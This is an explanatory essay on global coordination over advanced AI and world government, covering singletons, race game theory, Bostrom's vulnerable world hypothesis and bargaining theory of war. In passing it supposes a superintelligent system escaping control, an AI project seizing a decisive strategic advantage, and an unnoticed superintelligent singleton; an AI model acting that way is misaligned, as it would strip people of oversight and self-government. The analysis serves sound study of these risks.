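# Global coordination on advanced AI and the question of world government

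## What is being asked, and the terms it is asked in

Global coordination on advanced AI means joint action by states, companies and other powerful actors over how people build and use the most capable AI systems. World government means all humankind under one common political authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century for a universal monarch who could judge between quarrelling kings. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, that a world government should have sole control of offensive weapons. Advanced AI has given people new reasons to take up the idea. Whoever builds the most capable systems first might gain decisive power over everyone else, and the risks of those systems cross borders.

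Writers on the subject often conflate three claims. The first is that the actors who matter need to coordinate on advanced AI, or probably will. The second is that a world government will come, or ought to. The third is that a civilisation with a single decision-maker at the top would stay that way. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false.

States can coordinate without a world government. In the late twentieth century they agreed by treaty to restrict chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though no higher authority compelled them. They might restrict dangerous AI work in the same way for centuries without ever forming a world government. Any regime that did try to rule the planet might also soon break up, as Kant expected a universal monarchy to do.

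A world government could also arise without coordination. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar jump might take some country from 15% to 95%, which could be enough to conquer everyone else. If that happened, and each country could have managed the dangers of AI at home, there would be a world government even though nobody had needed to coordinate on AI. The conqueror's empire might still fall apart two hundred years later.

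The claim about stability is conditional, so it can be true even if no single decision-maker ever appears. For example, AI-run surveillance might make any world ruler impossible to remove, while defence is so much stronger than attack that nobody can become one. According to Assadi, a strong defensive advantage would let local authorities ignore their competitors and make their own choices. Coordination would then be much less necessary too.

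Each of the first two claims also joins a forecast to a judgement about what the world needs or ought to have, and a person can accept one without the other. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a federation of European sovereigns to end war among them. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational and the need for it real, but he did not expect the princes to accept it. Someone who expects a conqueror to take over the world, on the other hand, can forecast a world government and dread it.

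Lock-in, a state of affairs that is very unlikely to end once reached, could happen without a single ruler. *The Choice Transition* describes a point at which deliberate, farsighted steering becomes the main force in history, and those doing the steering can prevent the rise of any rival force they do not endorse. This shift would be unlikely ever to reverse, but the steering could come from many people with different preferences who have become good at foreseeing trouble and agreeing to avoid it.

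### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do almost all human work at least as well, or as cheaply, as people can. Assadi's definition is nearly the same, but others vary widely. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay of autumn 2026, requires only that a system match most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and by that standard he judges Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. His standard leaves out the physical world and most actual jobs. This omission matters a great deal for questions about world power, because a country whose AI can write software but cannot run a mine or a chip factory still depends on other people.

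There is disagreement about how close current systems come to the fuller definition. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Naam responds to forecasts of rapid progress in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest.

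Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The route usually proposed from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI ability that begins once AI does the work of improving AI. People cannot redesign their own brains, but an AGI could work on its own design, at first with about the skill of a human engineer. If it succeeded, the improved system would be a better engineer, and the next round of improvement would come faster, until further effort brought diminishing returns. Nobody knows whether the returns would last long enough for this to matter, but the possibility has serious attention. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

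The political worry is that one project might go through this process well ahead of the rest and gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out the case that such a project could become a de facto world government, whatever its founders intended. It rightly lists "an enlightened, globally coordinated response" as a separate possible outcome.

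### From coordination to singleton

In the study of international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Hedley Bull and other theorists of the "English school" argue that states with no common ruler can still form a society with norms and enforceable rules. Even Hobbes, whom later realists cite for a bleaker view, wrote that leagues between commonwealths were lawful and "profitable for the time they last".

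Coordination here means that separate actors adjust their conduct to reach a result that each prefers to acting alone. A common authority may help them, but they can coordinate without one. Coordination most often fails because of a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit everyone but no party can bind itself to keep it. Two companies can solve this with a contract that a court will enforce, but no court can compel two sovereign states. If such failures went on for long enough, they might lead to what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

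Global governance is coordination through established offices and procedures. The political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter describes it as "collective organization and regulation without coercion", and the lack of coercion distinguishes it from government. She has in mind networks of regulators, judges and police who work with their foreign counterparts on crime or pollution.

Most social scientists start from Max Weber's definition of a state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical violence within a territory. Other bodies may use force only as far as the state permits. Assadi defines a world government by extending this monopoly to all of human civilisation, including any part of it in space. The claim still has to succeed, so a United Nations resolution announcing a monopoly of force would not create a world government by itself. The force also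 has to be legitimate. Forethought therefore writes of a *de facto* world government, because an AI project could disarm every army on Earth without anyone accepting its right to do so.

Other writers define world government more or less strictly, which explains a fair amount of apparent disagreement. Richard Falk, who opposes world government, means by it at least the compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means of enforcement, and some centralised leadership. Alexander Wendt, who thinks a "world state" is inevitable, requires much less. His would need a binding procedure for decisions about collective force, but states could keep their armies and no single leader would need final authority. John Rawls rejects a world government with the legal powers of an ordinary central government, but would let international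 organisations impose sanctions and, in grave cases, intervene by military force. Someone could accept Rawls's whole case against world government and still support the scheme Thomas Pogge wants, in which central bodies have coercive powers in some areas while states keep ultimate authority in others.

The broadest of these terms, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The inhabitants of a singleton might still pursue conflicting goals and elect the people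 who decide. Pablo's entry for the Effective Altruism Forum uses a looser requirement, that humanity behave roughly like one coherent agent. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely than not, and says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

The definition of a singleton already implies much of its durability, because an agency that can prevent every threat to its supremacy should not fall to one. But Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", which leaves open that an agency could have this power today and lose it later. The useful question about permanence is therefore whether any real candidate, such as a world federation or a victorious AI project, would acquire this power and keep it.

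The terms differ on three scales: how many decision-makers are at the top, whether they rely on consent or coercion, and how many issues they cover.

| | Deciders at the top | What secures compliance | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Usually many | Usually consent and mutual watching; sometimes a common enforcer | Any number, often one |
| Global governance | Many, through shared bodies | Consent, with rewards and penalties short of force | A separate body for each issue |
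| World government | One authority, perhaps with divided powers | Force in reserve, and acceptance of the right to use it | Potentially all; a federation may leave most to its members |
| Singleton | One agency, which may consist of many people or machines | Anything that works, including shared values | All the major features of its domain |

### Hard cases

The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, are the standard example of order without a ruler. The economist Elinor Ostrom cited them against Garrett Hardin's argument that only state management or state-backed property rights could save a common resource from overuse. In the 1970s the fishers agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots, spaced so that boats would not interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved over by one every day, working through all the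 spots over a year. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says the rule is easy to enforce because someone else being in your spot is a big problem for you. The person harmed by a cheat is already there and has a strong reason to object.

This is only coordination, because there are many deciders who consent to rules on one issue. It is less clear how far the example applies to great powers. The fishers show that a group can run its own rules without calling on the state, but Alanya lies inside a state with courts and police, so the case does not show how the group would fare if a member threatened the others with armed force and there were no state to call on.

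Internet routing works worldwide across thousands of separately owned networks. Each network uses a shared standard, the border gateway protocol, to send its neighbours the list of addresses it can reach. No central authority can compel any of the networks by force. Routing is again plain coordination, and it shows that a worldwide, orderly system need not be a government. It is also an easy case, because a network that cuts itself off loses most of its value to its owner, whereas a state that secretly breaks an arms agreement may benefit.

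The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is part of global governance. It helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it judges to be trying to build weapons in breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has no troops. The power to enforce decisions directly does not seem enough to turn bodies like this into a world government, although Assadi says it would. An IAEA with a small armed force and authority over uranium alone would use coercion on one issue, and the states around it would still have their armies and their right to use them, so it would not have a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in Weber's sense.

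Still, Assadi's remark has some merit. To enforce a ban against even the strongest nuclear power, the agency would need more force than that power has. Even if its charter covered only uranium, it could use that force to impose its will on nearly any other issue, and only law and its own restraint would limit it. A single-purpose AI agency would face the same difficulty.

Assadi admits he cannot tell whether, by Weber's test, the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, which were in force from 1781 to 1789. A worldwide confederation of the same type would be just as hard to classify. Americans found the Articles too weak and replaced them, largely peacefully, with the federal constitution. Whether a state could secede remained an open legal question until the Civil War settled it. In the 1930s the federal government took on large new regulatory powers. No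 single date marks when many states became one, and the people who agreed to the early steps did not agree to the later ones. A country that joins a loose global body on AI therefore has reason to ask what the body might become, since a promise that it "is not a world government" describes only its present form.

Bostrom describes a moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough people accept the code and can easily check whether others follow it, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone joins. Bostrom counts this as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole of society. It would not be a world government, because no institution would hold a monopoly of force. It is even doubtful whether anyone would be making decisions. A code that only forbade murder would prescribe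 too little to count as a singleton.

The Alanya rota is also a self-enforcing code, though it covers only a few boats and one issue. If it covered enough people and issues, it would become a singleton on Bostrom's definition without ever having been a government. This is a problem for anyone who proposes coordination as the safe alternative to a single highest decision-maker, because very thorough coordination would itself be such a decision-maker. It also makes the singleton hypothesis less informative. The hypothesis would come true under either a global tyranny or a universal habit of good conduct, so it is little help in deciding which to prepare for.

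Bostrom also describes a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice. It might guarantee security or enforce a few background conditions and otherwise leave everyone alone. It would still be a singleton, because Bostrom defines the term by what an agency is able to do, and this machine could control taxation and territory even if it never did. Whether it is a world government depends on what people know and accept. If they set it up openly and agree that it has the right to act, it meets Weber's test. If they don't know it exists, it has made no claim to legitimacy that they could accept or refuse. On the scale of issues, it looks narrow if judged by what it does, but unlimited if judged by what it could do, which is mostly what matters to people who fear concentrated power.

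Last, suppose that one government rules the entire Earth while independent colonies thrive elsewhere in the solar system. This is a world government in everyday speech but not on Assadi's definition, because his "world" includes every place that humans or their successors control. He adds in the interview that a government on Earth would also have to be able to police space. It is not a singleton either. Bostrom explicitly excludes this case, though he allows that the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. Earth's government would again face rivals, with the same arms races and the same difficulty in making promises binding. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem would return whenever civilisations from different planets met.

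## Does advanced AI require global coordination?

Most arguments for global coordination on AI run roughly as follows:

1. Each developer gains by racing, whatever the others do.
2. If a race ends in disaster, the harm falls on everyone, including people who had no part in it.
3. No country or company can protect itself from that harm by acting alone.
4. So only coordination can avoid the harm.

A country that closed its AI laboratories would still face the risk of an accident at a laboratory elsewhere, and it would give up any benefits of the technology. This is a reason to coordinate, but it does not show what form coordination would take or whether it would succeed.

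### Two versions of the race

The choice facing two AI developers, A and B, is often described as a prisoner's dilemma. Each can hold back, building slowly and doing the full safety work, or race. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's ranking first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

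If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races either way, and so does B, so they get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would have had if both had held back.

The alternative is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare instead. In this game, both developers prefer joint restraint to any other outcome.

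| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two games need different kinds of enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, so trust doesn't help and the payoffs have to change. If the payoffs are amounts and not just rankings, a penalty of more than 1 for racing would make restraint A's better choice whatever B does, provided someone could detect racing and collect the penalty. In the stag hunt, A already wants to hold back if B will. If A thinks the chance of that is *q*, holding back is worth 1 + 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2 + *q*, so A should hold back if *q* is above one half. Inspections could therefore prevent a race without any punishment if they gave each side enough confidence in the other, but two developers who deeply distrust each other would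 still race.

Much therefore depends on which game AI developers are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a country that pauses for safety loses ground to one that doesn't. But the dilemma follows almost directly from this definition, which leaves out the possibility of a disaster that ruins both countries. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), include such a disaster and conclude that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They add that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. If so, treaty penalties would be useless in a true prisoner's dilemma over AI, leaving only an authority able to stop the race by force.

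Payoffs from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how the level of risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Two developers who always build safely earn 59 each, and two who always cut corners earn 68 each. One who cuts corners against a safe rival earns 121.6 and leaves the rival 5.4. But a developer who cuts corners keeps its earnings only if it escapes disaster. If the chance of disaster is below about 0.515, cutting corners is the best choice whatever the other developer does. Between 0.515 and 0.921 the game is a stag hunt, and above 0.921 building safely is always the best choice. The payoffs also imply that below about 0.13 both developers do better when both cut corners than when both build safely, so the two of them face no dilemma.

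These thresholds depend on prizes chosen for an experiment, so they don't predict what real companies would do. With these payoffs, the developers are still in a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is 20%, a risk that would appal most of the public. The disaster in this game ruins only the developer who cut corners. If it also harmed bystanders, they would want restraint at levels of risk that the players were willing to accept.

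The game may also change over time. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that disputes over fishing and pollution start as prisoner's dilemmas and later become stag hunts, because an overfished sea leaves less for cheats to take and neighbours who deal with each other every year can punish them. The post argues that AGI lacks these correctives, since capability does not run out with use, the first to arrive may settle the matter in one round, and rivals cannot easily see each other's safety failures. The game could still change, because a developer who races may lose control of what it builds and so never get the benefits of winning. This would affect developers' conduct only if they believed it, so shared evidence about the dangers of AI is a condition of coordination as well as a reason for it.

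### How much safety a race leaves

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

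A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its safety level while the others kept theirs. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. Gain and loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so

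*s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

If each team knows its own capability, the strong ones can afford precautions while the weak ones take risks to catch up. If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader's safety level is that gap divided by *e*, again up to 1, so a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

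| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually increase the risk. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge, and the model's safest case is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The first two patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them, but concede that secrecy could hinder trust.

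In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), ask when two firms would do this voluntarily. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. High risk, patient firms and fast safety progress all favour pacing. But in one version of the model, the firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI development can.

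*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. This is probably compatible with the 2013 finding, though it looks like the reverse. In the older model, the teams choose once, and a leader mainly uses information to judge how close the runner-up is. When firms choose repeatedly, each also needs to see whether the other is still holding back. Any real agreement would have to last for years, so the newer result is the better guide to how much openness it would need.

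### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A more general argument for coordination is about technology as a whole. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

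His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

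- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

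Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives can bring it about | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Very effective policing in every state |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
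| 2b | A great many people each gain from an act that does slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" | More caution, and a way to stop less cautious people |

Bostrom classifies a race to superintelligence as Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He compares this to a hypothetical in which the Manhattan Project's scientists calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not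 wait. An AI that let any small group design a deadly pathogen would instead be a Type 1 vulnerability. The remedy for that would be tight domestic policing, which does not stop two governments from racing each other.

He considers two other responses before settling on policing and global governance. The first is to restrict technology. Halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but people can try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The second is to change what people want. This could help if it made a few powerful states more peaceful, but he guesses that even halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%.

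For policing, Bostrom imagines a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI reviews the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would mean being able to reliably settle the most dangerous disputes between states, even when a state has strong reasons to break its word. For the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone would be enough. Bostrom argues that neither capacity can be built quickly, and points out that decades of nuclear danger produced only limited disarmament.

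Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also declines to weigh these remedies against the danger of tyranny. The urn metaphor oversimplifies one thing that matters for AI. Whether a technology devastates the world depends on what defences exist when it arrives, and AI might supply some of them. Bostrom accepts that the order of inventions matters.

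Bostrom's argument for sweeping new powers also rests on the need to cope with any black ball, including ones nobody has thought of. If the worry is specifically AI development, a regime limited to AI might be enough. Bostrom himself says it may be prudent to start with the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear.

### Futures that nobody chooses

Bostrom's earlier paper on the singleton lists four problems that may have no solution while many independent powers remain at the top:

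- Arms races in powerful weapons, which are costly even if war never comes.
- A race to colonise space that would burn up resources all could have shared.
- Extreme inequality, if one state or small group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against the rest.
- Evolution in a direction that ends in some terrible form of life. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits bring success.

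Preventing extreme inequality is an odd reason to create a singleton, since a group far enough ahead to cause such inequality might well form one itself. Bostrom answers that a singleton created before any group pulled that far ahead could share the gains more fairly.

Assadi's main subject is also undirected evolution, and his historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. When they fought foragers over land, they tended to win, and the foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose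 it, and preferring to forage did not help a band keep its land.

AI might produce something similar. Digital minds that people could copy and modify would evolve very quickly under competition. The most successful might be those that loved work most, or feared failure most, and over time such minds could come to make the world's decisions. Assadi grants that modern countries keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. But he suspects that they may not always be able to. They can now because people are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out every such practice, but either condition could end.

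He sees three escapes from such a future:

- A world government could forbid practices that win competitions but that nobody wants.
- Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a common ruler.
- A strong defensive advantage would let each community ignore its competitors.

The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands had this last protection for as long as no farming people could reach them by sea.

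If there is no way to avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these escapes, then its probability is at least the probability that all three fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If, for example, each escape had a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the bound would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. This is only a lower bound, because a world government might exist and still allow competition to continue. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first. If that chance were 20%, the 12.5% would fall to 10%.

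The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the future must be evolutionary if all three escapes fail. If there were a 40% chance of avoiding an evolutionary future by some other route, the bound in the example would drop from 12.5% to 7.5%. Assadi's more modest point still holds, because pushing the bound below 1% would take a lot of confidence about the distant future. A person would have to think each escape at least about 78% likely to work, given that the earlier ones had failed, or be nearly certain of one of them.

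### Defence and deterrence

Strong defences might let a country protect itself from other people's AI on its own. Better software could close the security holes that AI attackers exploit, and early detection could contain an engineered disease. Assadi mentions the more remote possibility that the physics of space favours defenders, since the expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach. But he thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour attackers or defenders. A country would also need defences against every serious threat, and protection from cyberattacks would not help against a pandemic or a superintelligent system that has escaped control.

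Deterrence might stop a race even where defence fails. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had fairly secure means of nuclear retaliation, and neither has attacked the other with nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much credit deterrence deserves for this. In his notes, Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the chance of avoiding nuclear war was below 50%, but also the view of Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller that the risk was always very low. He also quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who claimed that for a time the United States knew exactly where Soviet submarines were. If that is true, Soviet retaliation was less certain than most strategists believed.

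AI lacks some of the conditions that helped states control nuclear weapons. *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that a state that loses a race to superintelligence may have no way to strike back. Data centres are also harder to monitor than nuclear tests, and states may have only years, not decades, to build the necessary diplomacy. Some strategists propose that states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, though the scheme has many critics. If it worked, it would be close to coordination. Each government would hold back because the other could see what it was doing and punish it, and both would prefer that result to racing, even though they had signed no agreement.

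### How large the risk is, and who bears it

The case for global coordination is weakest if the danger is small or confined to one country. Many harms from AI, such as fraud or unfair decisions about loans, fall mostly within one country, and its government can regulate them on its own. Competition may also reward safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats AI races as a real danger but notes that legal liability and customers' preference for reliable systems can change the outcome. This argument is more convincing for everyday failures than for catastrophic ones. A company loses customers if its product keeps breaking, but it can't pay damages for the collapse of civilisation, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent one.

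Delay also has a downside. Bostrom observes that people who care most about those now alive may see the world as constantly losing value, because people keep dying of ageing and other causes that better technology might prevent. Someone who put the risk of an AI disaster at 1% and expected large medical benefits could reasonably prefer a fast race to a slow agreement. But other people would bear much of that risk without having been asked.

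An AI race can also do harm even if no AI system fails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. So even someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has reason to want some understanding between Washington and Beijing, though perhaps only the ordinary kind that prevents wars.

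Finally, uncontrolled competition might turn out well. Assadi does not define an evolutionary future as bad, and he notes that evolutionary processes largely produced today's world, which contains many good things. But he sees no reason to expect what succeeds in competition to match perfectly what is good. The descendants of those malnourished early farmers did become richer and healthier than their ancestors, but it took thousands of years, and nothing about farming guaranteed it.

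## Would rival powers reach a deal?

Optimists argue that rival powers will eventually reach an agreement on advanced AI. A war or a race uses up money, lives and safety that a deal could save, so some deal should leave each side better off than fighting or racing would. When rivals fail to reach such a deal, it is usually because they have bad information or can't trust each other's promises, and better technology might fix both problems.

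### The bargain that beats fighting

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard mathematical form of the first half of this argument. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 in the fighting whoever wins. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both.

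In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs, all as fractions of the prize, both sides would accept any share for A from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the costs, so a more destructive contest leaves more room for a deal. The same reasoning applies to an AI race. If a race had a 20% chance of ruining both sides and no other cost, it would be worth 48 to A and 32 to B, and A's share could be anything from 48 to 68.

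Fearon assumes that the odds of winning a war have some true value, that leaders do not enjoy gambling with the stakes, and that the parties can divide the prize. Being first to superintelligence looks hard to divide, but rivals can share the benefits or compensate each other with something else. Princes used to buy and sell provinces, and Mafia families have apparently drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) adds that a dispute over an indivisible prize is a problem of trust. If the prize is worth 100, a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of winning it is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Both expect less than that from war, but the loser would have to accept the draw.

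### When each side expects to win

Now suppose A has private reasons for putting its chance of winning at 0.85, while B still believes it is 0.6. A expects 75 from fighting and will take no less, but B will concede at most 70, so no split satisfies both. With these costs, no deal is possible whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than 0.2.

A could try to show B its evidence, but B has reason to doubt it, because A would also claim to be strong if it were weak, to get better terms. The Soviet Union reportedly had the same aircraft circle back over its military parades to make its air force look larger. Honest disclosure can also destroy the advantage it reveals. If A's confidence rests on a flaw in B's computer networks, telling B about the flaw lets B repair it.

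AI probably makes such disagreements more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, adds that satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs. Well-placed spies would help, because the security that stops a rival from stealing an AI system also stops the rival from learning how capable the system is.

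### When nobody can trust tomorrow's terms

Two rivals can agree about all the odds and still fail to make a deal, because neither can commit now to what it will do later. In a simplified version of Fearon's model of preventive war, rival A's chance of winning is 0.6 today, but everyone knows it will be 0.95 once A's new AI is ready. The prize pays out 10 before that change and 90 after it.

If B fights now, it can expect 30, as before. If it waits, A will be able to demand the entire remaining 90, since B would by then expect only 4.5 from a war that costs 10. A can offer at most the whole early payout of 10 as compensation, so B does better to fight now. Both would prefer a lasting split of 60 for A and 40 for B. A might sincerely promise this, but after the change it could take more and nobody could stop it.

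The speed of the shift matters a great deal in this example. If the early payout were 40 instead of 10, A could offer B enough to make it wait. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of bargaining failure that theorists had treated separately, and an intelligence explosion would be about as large and rapid as a shift could get. B also need not fear an attack to have a reason to fight. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

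An advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, and with probability 0.45 if B does. A would want at least 65 to hold back, but B would leave it at most 55, so no division of the prize would keep both from attacking first. Fearon thinks such cases are unusual, and that first-strike advantages mostly cause trouble by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. AI-assisted cyberattacks might narrow it further.

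More information does not solve a commitment problem, and it can make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were at first very unsure of Hitler's ambitions and made a series of concessions. As they learned more, they became surer that they would rather fight him than satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating a German wish to annex land in the east. Even with perfect knowledge of each other's intentions, the two countries might still have gone to war.

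With AI, uncertainty could even help rivals reach a deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a rival of the United States may doubt that AI can deliver world domination at all, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would use such power to destroy other countries' independence. In the earlier example, suppose B puts the chance of the shift at 40% and expects 40% of the later payout, or 36, if the shift doesn't happen. If B also gets all of the early payout of 10 as compensation, waiting is now worth 10 + 0.6 × 36 = 31.6, slightly more than war. News of a breakthrough in A's laboratories could wipe out that difference.

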